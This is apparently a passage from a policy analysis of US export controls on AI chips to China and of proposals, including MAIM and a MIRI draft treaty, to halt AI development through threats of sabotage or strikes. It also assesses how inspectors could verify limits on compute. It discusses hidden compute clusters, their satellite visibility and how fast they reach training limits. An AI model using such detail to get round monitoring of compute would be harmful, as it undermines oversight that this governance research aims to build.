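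The sliding scale had a limit, because each improvement in American chips let China buy better ones a few years later. The goal of as large a lead as possible has no such limit, because no degree of Chinese backwardness would be enough. Stating that goal is close to the opposite of declaring limited aims. Sullivan added that the controls on Russia had shown that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their forces over time, and Chinese officials could read those remarks too.

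*US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a note to clients from the American law firm Covington, described the October rules as part of a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed.

Sullivan became better known for a narrower formula, "small yard, high fence", which meant strict controls on a few technologies with military importance and ordinary trade in the rest. In a speech at Brookings in April 2023, he denied that the controls were a technology blockade. The formula limits how many technologies the controls cover, but it sets no end date, no conditions for lifting them, and no limit on how far China should fall behind in those technologies. An official in Beijing could therefore believe both that the controls are narrow and that the US wants the largest possible lead in the technologies they cover.

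The Trump administration described the aim differently again when it loosened the controls. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's much stronger H200 and equivalent chips with case-by-case review. The Bureau wanted to maintain American "technological superiority" and keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Unlike the lead Sullivan wanted, this aim has a stopping point, since the United States could sell China quite good chips and still stay ahead.

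The Bureau's conditions for these sales applied to companies, so China's government could do nothing to earn the sales or ensure that they continued. The seller had to show that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Buyers had to screen their customers, and sellers had to list remote users in China and seven other places.

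The Bureau's November 2026 rule aimed to make it harder for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. In 2022, the Bureau had objected to China developing AI "for uses that are contrary to" American interests. The 2026 wording covers training advanced models for any purpose, though the Bureau's reason was still that such models could support weapons work and cyber-attacks.

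### Why Washington widened the controls

| Date | Change | Reason the US government gave | Who could meet a condition for relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools for China | Chinese military modernisation, nuclear weapons, surveillance | No condition for China |
| October 2023 | More chipmaking tools, and tool controls on 21 more countries | Closing loopholes | No condition for China |
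| January 2025 | Chip licences for a broad set of other countries, never enforced | Keeping chips from malicious actors | Countries and companies that accepted security measures |
| September 2025 | Controls on companies at least half owned by listed ones, suspended in November | Closing a route through subsidiaries | Listed companies, by applying for removal |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | American technological superiority | Sellers and buyers |
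| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies, and on chip sales to five more countries | Preventing evasion | Data centres and exporters, by getting licences |

Most of these changes block new ways of getting chips and tools that the Bureau already controlled. After the first rule, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just under the limits, and the October 2023 update restricted those chips too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the update also extended the controls on chipmaking tools beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Officials expected to revise the rules at least once a year.

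The US government argues that export controls must widen to keep the same effect, because buyers find ways around a fixed rule. Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the chips anywhere in the world, but they could get much the same result by renting them remotely from Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security called its November 2026 controls a "logical extension" of existing ones. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said the rule would stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The Bureau also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, because they pose less of a threat. It would have had little reason to do so if it simply wanted to damage Chinese technology companies.

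The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule is harder to describe as closing loopholes, because it would have required exporters to get authorisation to ship advanced chips to many countries that were not under embargo. The controls would have covered most of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the Bureau wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to places that accepted security measures. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

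Domestic politics also affected the timing. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connects the November rule to the resignation a week earlier of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which had increased concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions that Congress would scrutinise the administration's approach closely. The press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. All these participants are potential spoilers for Beijing, because a promise from the Commerce Department would not bind them.

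### How China read the controls

Chinese officials have consistently rejected the stated aims of the controls. In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokeswoman said the United States had abused export controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). Guo said in November that Washington was suppressing China's high-tech industries. In November 2022 the state broadcaster CGTN published an opinion piece by Lamb (2022) that attributed the new American strategy to a Cold War mentality.

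The United States announced only narrow limits on its chip controls, saying that they covered few technologies and served security purposes. It never said that it would be content with a particular lead or that it would lift the controls if China took particular steps, so China had no such promise to disbelieve. Chinese officials may have taken Sullivan at his word about the size of the lead.

China's public complaints are also weak evidence of what its government privately believes. Even if it fully accepted the American explanation, it would still have reason to denounce the controls as a pretext, because doing so might win sympathy in the third countries that Washington wants to enforce them. Investing in domestic chips would make sense whether China believed the motive was narrow security or a wish to cripple Chinese technology, because its companies would be short of the same chips in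 both cases.

The later rules give some support to Chinese suspicions but do not settle the matter. The controls expanded to cover more tools, more countries and rented computing, as a target would expect if the declared limits were insincere. But Washington also dropped the Diffusion Rule and allowed H200 sales, and a government seeking the largest possible lead would probably not have allowed China to buy chips of that quality. The safest inference for Beijing may have been that American policy would soon change again for reasons unrelated to Chinese conduct.

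China's complaint that the US broke an understanding is more specific. On 9 November 2026 both governments extended a trade truce for two months. A week later the Bureau issued the rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from an important consensus between the leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

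The Bureau's published suspension covered subsidiaries of listed companies but not remote access, so the new rule did not break its written terms. Yet a government that has just extended a truce may expect the other side not to add new restrictions, even ones the text does not cover. The two leaders were friendly in public, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. Analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new curbs would test the détente.

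### Domestic chips, rare earths and the trade truce

China responded to the controls by trying to replace the technology it could no longer buy, rather than by slowing its AI development. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the 2022 rule was meant to keep Chinese factories from making logic chips finer than about 16 nanometres. In 2024 the Chinese government set up its third national chip fund, worth about $47 billion. It had started the first in 2014, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy more than they created one.

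China also found a way to hurt the United States with export controls of its own. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. It began controlling exports of some of them in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls that October (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). In 2024, it had announced that it would in principle refuse to export to the United States certain items related to gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment.

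China's October 2025 controls came ten days after the US rule on subsidiaries, known as the Affiliates Rule. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended the rule for a year, six weeks after it took effect. In exchange, China suspended the October controls and agreed to issue general licences for rare earths and certain other metals, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

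This looks more like successful coercion, by China, than anything the United States achieved with its chip controls. The United States suspended a specific, recent measure, and the suspension was easy to check. But the bargain also covered tariffs and port fees, so the rare-earth controls may not explain all of it. China did not get the chip controls lifted, which suggests that Washington valued them more than relief from the pressure on its supply of metals. It may also mean that Beijing never firmly demanded their removal.

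The truce kept the pressure on China because the Affiliates Rule would return if nobody acted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) wrote the rule's return on 10 November 2026 into the regulations. The text does not mention China's side of the bargain, so it gives Beijing no condition it could meet to prevent the return.

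When the one-year suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule only until 10 January 2027. China likewise extended its suspension of the curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony only until 27 January (People's Daily, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Short extensions limit what each side loses if the other cheats, but they also mean that neither can count on the relief for long. Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Chinese experts wanted Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

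On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on AI. The draft would add 40 technologies to a national catalogue, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The prohibited items include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft also covers design technologies for advanced AI chips. Chinese analysts explained that China used to import most of its technology and now also exports it.

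China's commerce ministry called its proposed revision of export controls routine and said it was not directed at any specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) nevertheless presented it as a move in China's competition with Washington. So China, too, has had its claim of limited aims doubted abroad. The draft leaves foreigners access to Chinese models over the internet, which suggests that China wants to keep control of the technology while still selling its use. Like the American chip rules, the draft is a form of denial, because foreign governments could do nothing to be exempted.

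### What the controls imply for a demand to halt AI

The United States never demanded that China halt AI development, so China's continued development should not count as a failure in estimates of how often compellence works. The controls do show that a target pressured without stated terms looks for substitutes and ways to retaliate, both of which make it harder to coerce later.

If the United States did demand a halt, it could offer to lift the chip controls in return. This would be a weak incentive if much of the damage from the controls is to the training that the country would have to stop. Suppose that chips are worth 100 to a country when it can buy them freely, 60 for training leading AI models and 40 for everything else. The controls cut these values to 20 and 15, so the country loses 65. If it stopped training leading models in return for relief, it would give up the remaining 20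 from training and recover at most 25 in other uses. It would therefore accept only if it thought the chance of relief was above 80 percent. The other 40 of the loss is training value, which it would not recover by complying.

In this invented example, if better domestic chips raised the value of continued training from 20 to 30, the country would refuse even if it fully trusted the promise. Years of denying the country chips can therefore leave too little leverage for a later demand. A coercer might still do better by offering something other than chips, or by halting its own training as well.

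Lifting the controls would also give the target chips it could use to break the agreement, so the coercer would want to track them. The conditions on H200 sales are a modest precedent because they require sellers to list remote users.

A demand to halt would also add to controls that Washington has justified by citing nuclear weapons, surveillance, human rights and technological leadership. Unless Washington specified which of these controls would end after a halt, China would face entangled demands like those that kept South Africa out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Affiliates Rule shows that the two governments can separate one measure from the rest and trade it for another, as they have done, first for a year and then for two months.

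## Proposals to stop AI development by threat

Several writers have proposed using threats to stop AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early proposal in TIME in 2023. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he called for an international moratorium on developing the most advanced AI and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Later proposals are more detailed, but most explain the punishment much better than what a country would get for stopping.

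### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in a 2025 paper. They thought the great powers already had reason to expect sabotage of any bid for superintelligence, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They wanted to make the threat of sabotage explicit so that the standoff would be stable.

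The threats are mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks has said that running thousands of AIs to do fully automated research could be a red line, meaning an act that would trigger punishment. The threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The United States and China would each make these threats and limit their own projects.

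As long as nobody has started a recursion, the threat is deterrence, because a state complies by not starting one. This may soon change. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that, according to the Washington think tank IFP, said those companies were close to fully automating AI research. If a rival has already handed its research over to AI systems, the same red line requires it to take the work back, which makes the threat compellence and calls for stronger assurances.

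MAIM implies a promise not to sabotage a state that stays below the red line. In their defence of MAIM for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend talks to clarify red lines and inspections to show that nobody has crossed them, which would help a state know how to avoid sabotage. They also want states to tie sabotage formally to concrete national security interests, which is the closest they come to proposing that states declare limited aims.

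However, they do not say what a state that has crossed the line must do to end the attacks. That state would not know whether it had to stop the automated research, admit inspectors or give up its chips. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to be needed for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

They also argue that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the attacker, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project regardless of who is behind it. This may be true of deterrence, but a target cannot bargain with an attacker it cannot identify, and a secret attacker cannot promise to stop. A laboratory that had complied might also mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage and conclude that complying had not stopped the attacks.

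### Red lines further from superintelligence

MIRI tested MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on work by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation. Taking the unwanted action must require crossing the red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state must appear able and willing to carry out the threat. The punishment must outweigh the gains from defiance, and the target must respond to costs and benefits.

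The essay finds that MAIM's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage would probably only delay a rival. Its seven conditions cover the parts of the compliance rule that concern the chance of punishment after defiance, the cost of the punishment and the value of the activity, but not the chance of punishment after compliance. A threat could therefore meet all seven and still fail because the target isn't assured that complying would prevent punishment.

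The essay recommends drawing the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to observe from outside than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But chip factories and large data centres already exist, so a demand to close them would be compellence. The demand is also much larger, because the target would have to give up advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits.

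The essay mentions "credible assurances" only as a subject for future research, and it means assurances about sharing the benefits of AI. Sharing the benefits would be a reward, but a state that closed its chip factories would still not know whether the threats against it would end.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

The draft treaty that MIRI published later in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop advancing AI and prevent everyone else from doing so. The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure the scale of training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.

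Coalition inspectors would monitor training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. Members would also ban research that makes advanced AI cheaper to train or the agreement harder to verify.

Developers had already trained models above the limit, so the agreement would require the leading countries to stop work in progress. They could keep running existing models under supervision, so they would give up less by complying.

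The agreement has no end date. The drafters suggest that world leaders might lift the restrictions after years of success in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls against misuse. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

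All of these are results that no country could achieve alone. Lifting the restrictions would take the consent of both Washington and Beijing, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. But it would be prolonging its own halt too, so it would have less reason to do this than a government that keeps sanctions on another country.

A country that stayed out would have a clearer way to end the pressure. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and they could impose sanctions. It could end the chip ban by joining and accepting inspections, after which members would normally approve its chip purchases. Buying chipmaking equipment would be harder, because the United States and China would both have to approve each sale, even to a member.

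Leaving the agreement would be much harder than joining. A member would have to give a year's notice and, under supervision, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. The others could still attack it later if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

The draft's most severe threat applies to members and non-members alike. Any member with credible evidence that a state was working towards superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. Unauthorised development above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose, so states would know what to avoid.

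This proposal has the most explicit assurances of those discussed here. A member taking Protective Actions must publish a statement that explains their purpose, identifies the targeted activities and assets, states the conditions for stopping, and commits the member to stop once the target meets them. The draft forbids using the actions as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory or resources.

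The attacks must end when the coalition certifies that the banned work has stopped, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decides the threat has passed. The target can bring about the first two itself, so they are more useful as exit conditions than the drafters' general remark that force should stop once the threat is clearly gone.

No independent body would check whether an attacker kept its word. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would review each attack, but it would decide by consensus. If the United States bombed a country that had already complied, a ruling against the United States would apparently need American agreement. Members would also promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions that follow the rules.

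The drafters' precedents would not reassure a target either. They cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but caution that precedents show only that such measures are feasible. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months after the June 2025 strikes, and the United States had told Iraq before the 1998 bombing that disarming would not end the sanctions.

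The drafters also describe a gradual path to the agreement. The United States and China could start by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure. Keeping that promise would give each country a small reputation for restraint before either had to stop developing AI.

### Stopping China from getting AGI first

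In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. He considers the choices the United States and China would face in four phases, from when both are pursuing AGI to when both have it. He expects that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence to become dominant.

Wilkins quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattacks. According to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, the military strikes he discussed could be preventive, coming before China had AGI. He wanted American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

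The nine recommendations in the CNAS report's summary include setting up diplomatic channels with China, but also denying it American technology and preparing to steal AGI if China gets it first. None of them would give China anything in return for holding back or specifies what holding back would mean.

A surprise strike on a data centre would be denial. If Washington threatened the strike in advance, that would be deterrence, and China's leaders would need to know which projects would trigger a strike and which would be safe.

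Stokes also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley's, does not treat it as the main goal. A government that places only moderate value on AGI might give it up fairly readily if it believed its other AI projects would be left alone. But a threat to bomb its data centres might convince it that AGI is more valuable than it had thought.

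| Proposal | Demand | Threat | Promise to a target that complies | When the pressure ends | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | No fully automated AI research or other destabilising project | Sabotage, rising to strikes and wider hostilities | Implied: no sabotage below the red line | No stated condition | Mostly deterrence |
| MIRI's earlier red lines | No advanced chipmaking, or no large concentrations of chips | Denial, in unspecified form | Left to future research | No stated condition | Mostly compellence |
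| Draft US–China agreement | Limits on training, chips and research | Chip bans and sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or strikes | Supervised use of chips, and no conquest or regime change | Outsiders join, or a target stops the banned work or gives up its chips | Both |
| Stokes's options | China should not get AGI first | Sabotage or strikes | None in the recommendations | No stated condition | Denial, or deterrence if announced |

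### Threats against a nuclear-armed state

William Hartung, an arms analyst, warned that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a war between two nuclear powers, 华侨网 reported. He called it extremely reckless to attack the sites over how China might use them. The risk of war also gives Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. When Kennedy threatened the nuclear-armed Soviet Union over Cuba, he paired the threat with a public pledge and a secret concession.

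In a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez, two guests argue that even a state with a huge lead in AGI could not fully impose its will on an adversary that could still respond with a devastating nuclear strike. AI might help the leading state find the adversary's weapons, but the state could not test a disarming attack on the real target, so it could never be nearly certain of success. If the guests are right, a nuclear power has less to fear from a rival's AGI, and so less reason to risk war to stop it.

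Hendrycks and Khoja, in AI Frontiers, think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to act while its weapons still protected it. Its threat is therefore most believable when the target thinks the government fears superintelligence enough to risk nuclear war. Stokes doubts that a lead in AI would automatically bring dominance. That view would make an American threat to strike less convincing, since it suggests that Washington could live with a Chinese lead.

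A threat of covert sabotage is much easier to believe. Stokes thinks a cyberattack on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence and cyber agencies already prepare for such operations. However, MIRI expects sabotage only to slow development, because developers can resume from an earlier version of a model. In the exercises it describes, in which participants act out an AI race, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both kept making progress. MIRI reports no exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development, but it notes that the sample is small.

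Physical attacks can interrupt computing. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to flyingpenguin's *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*. The attacks disabled two of the three groups of data centres in the Emirates that were supposed to back each other up. But temporarily interrupting cloud services is much easier than ending a national AI programme, and Iran was not attacking the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

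The United States and China can therefore make a believable threat of mild punishment or a less believable threat of severe punishment. The draft agreement largely avoids this trade-off when the target is a small country, but not when it is the United States, China or Russia.

### What a target saves by stopping

Another objection applies even if the target fully believes the threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom AI Frontiers quotes, observe that halting an AI programme is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. Under the compliance rule, if the punishment is only the loss of the programme, then C equals V, and the left side becomes (q_d − q_c) × V, which can never be greater than V. A threat only to destroy a programme therefore cannot persuade a state to give it up.

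A threat of sabotage alone can deter a state from starting an AI project, but it cannot stop one the state has already paid for. Suppose, for illustration, that a project would be worth 100 to a state and cost 30 to build. If the state thinks the chance of sabotage is above 70 percent, it will not start, because it expects to get back less than it spends. Once it has spent the 30, stopping will not recover the money, so it carries on.

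The threat can also work if complying lets the state keep something that an attack would destroy. Suppose the project's chips would still be worth 30 for ordinary uses. The state gets 30 if it stops, or 130 if it continues and escapes sabotage, so it stops if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above about 77 percent. This threshold depends on how confident the state is that it will keep the chips. If it saw an even chance of losing them after complying, stopping would be worth only 15, and it would continue unless it thought the chance of sabotage was above about 88 percent. The draft agreement's promise of supervised chip use therefore makes the threat more effective as well as less harsh.

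A coercer could also threaten more than the programme. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably need threats against assets unrelated to AI, because a delay seems minor compared with a chance at world dominance. This would increase C, but also turn a fairly contained threat of denial into a threat of wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival continues, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods might also steer it towards safer ones. They add that a rival that kept going despite repeated sabotage and refused to negotiate would reveal its belligerent intentions.

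However, continuing AI development under attack is weak evidence that a government is belligerent. It may refuse because it expects the sabotage to continue even if it stops, as Saddam Hussein expected sanctions to continue even if he complied. If the coercer mistook this fear for ambition, it might escalate against a state that would have accepted better terms.

### Where to draw the line

Critics of MAIM doubt that the coercer could detect a recursion in time to respond. According to AI Frontiers, David Abecassis of MIRI thinks one might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If a recursion took only a few weeks, the coercer would have hardly any time to issue a demand and wait for the target to comply. It would have to strike first or do nothing, so promises of relief would have no effect.

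A recursion may also have no obvious beginning. MIRI notes that AI speeds up researchers gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and they often improve models after training. A foreign government would know even less. It could demand inspections, but it would have to threaten the target to get them, and its threat to punish violations is hard to believe if it cannot detect them. MIRI suggests that the government might have to solve this problem by threatening assets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI.

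Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws also work despite loose terms such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja reject thresholds as empty as "AGI" but expect continuing talks to make vague lines clearer.

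The cyberattack example may not carry over to AI. A country loses little by staying far from the line and not attacking a power grid, but AI developers would have to work close to the line to remain competitive. Courts also decide what "reasonable" means in a dispute, whereas a state accused of crossing a vague AI red line would have only its accuser's interpretation. Vagueness is more harmful in compellence, where the target has to know how far to pull back. The Stimson Center found that non-specific American demands were less likely to succeed.

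The threshold in Stokes's scenario is AGI, but he acknowledges in the CNAS report that its emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. He recommends that the United States develop ways to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. That might produce a better red line, but China would also need to know what it was. The draft agreement sets a precise limit on training operations, but its drafters expect the coalition to revise it, so complying with the limit one year might not be enough the next.

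### Escalation

Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that races towards superintelligence are dangerous with or without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect clearer warnings, inspections and graduated responses to make miscalculation less likely. They may be right about the race, but announcing that some projects deserve sabotage also gives every state more reason to hide its projects, which would make intelligence about them worse.

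Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to start a conflict over AI. They draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

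The disagreement over resilience is partly about which danger to prevent. Resilience makes a surprise attack less tempting because the attack would achieve less, so a government that mainly fears war between rivals has good reason to prefer it. But resilience also makes threats of sabotage less effective, including threats meant to stop a project that its developers might not be able to control. A government that mainly fears losing control of superintelligence therefore has reason to want every superintelligence project, including its own, to be vulnerable to sabotage.

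### Mutual restraint

Mazarr favours mutual restraint, in which each power limits its own most dangerous work in return for similar limits by the other. This could lower V, the value to the target of continuing. Suppose a government values its programme at 40, and 25 of this comes from fear that its rival will get there first. If the punishment is 100, with a probability of 0.5 after defiance and 0.2 after compliance, complying reduces the expected punishment by only 30, so the government refuses. If the rival also stopped, V would fall to 15 and the same threat would succeed.

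The United States and China could begin without a threat. According to CNAS, their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. IFP recommends using the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. In their July letter, the employees called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

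Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary halts without some way to detect and prevent violations. They think deterrence would encourage cooperation by pushing states to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. But inspections would also help the coercer find targets, so a state frightened by a threat might resist them more. If both governments accepted inspections before either made a threat, each would run the same risk. The draft agreement reserves the threat for whoever breaks the rules, but it depends on Washington and Beijing wanting the halt enough to impose it on themselves.

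## Whether a promise to stop would be believed in the AI case

In the draft agreement between the United States and China, a country under attack can end the attack by verifiably stopping the banned work. A government would rely on that promise only if it thought the attacker could tell that the work had stopped, because otherwise it might shut down its programme and still be attacked by mistake.

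### What outsiders can see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay on MAIM, gives reasons to doubt that the United States and China could follow each other's progress. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much, and senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to catch, and at many laboratories at once. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal its secrets.

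These difficulties lead to two kinds of error. Missing a breach lowers q_d, the target's estimate of its chance of punishment if it defies the demand. A false alarm raises q_c, its estimate of that chance if it complies. In the essay's hypothetical example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotages it. Suppose a coercer with good intelligence would punish 90 percent of violators and 10 percent of those who complied. A punishment of 100 could then make a target give up a programme worth less than 80. If poor intelligence changed those shares to 60 and 30 percent, the same punishment would work only on programmes worth less than 30.

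Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang foresaw part of this problem. They wanted states to learn to tell destabilising projects from ordinary data centres, and expected AI-assisted verification to help eventually. AI Frontiers objects that such tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. But this objection applies mainly to remote monitoring, and a target that wants relief has a reason to let inspectors in.

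In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced logic chips. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power.

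Finding hidden chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellite images help investigators find large data centres, because these need unusual cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones.

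The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how long a cluster would take to reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations. It assumes that each chip, an Nvidia H100 or equivalent, averages 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Chips in the cluster | Power | What a satellite would show if nobody hid the site | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Obvious data centre | 6 hours |
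| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a small building | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive | 4 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit within a month. But the limit is low, and the same cluster would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors who miss small breaches could still prevent a large one, as long as better algorithms do not make small runs dangerous. Deliberate concealment weakens this argument, because Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

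Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are being used for. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Russian missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). AI has no equivalent test, because computations leave no physical traces (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*).

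Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power, but the target then can't use the chip for anything. A narrower demand, such as a limit on training, lets the target keep using its chips for other work but is harder to check. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want to avoid this trade-off by putting a secure processor beside each chip to block forbidden computations without revealing the permitted ones. The technology may be several years away.

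Limits on research are the hardest to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models. Some ideas must be tested at scale, which is easier to detect. Scher also estimates that at most tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so rewards for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers might expose a secret project. These methods would become less useful as AI systems take over the research.

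### How far the demand extends

A coercer can state a precise limit on training, but that does not settle which limit is right. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interviewee described "an inherent struggle" over red lines. The more concrete the line, the less closely it tracks the danger people are worried about.

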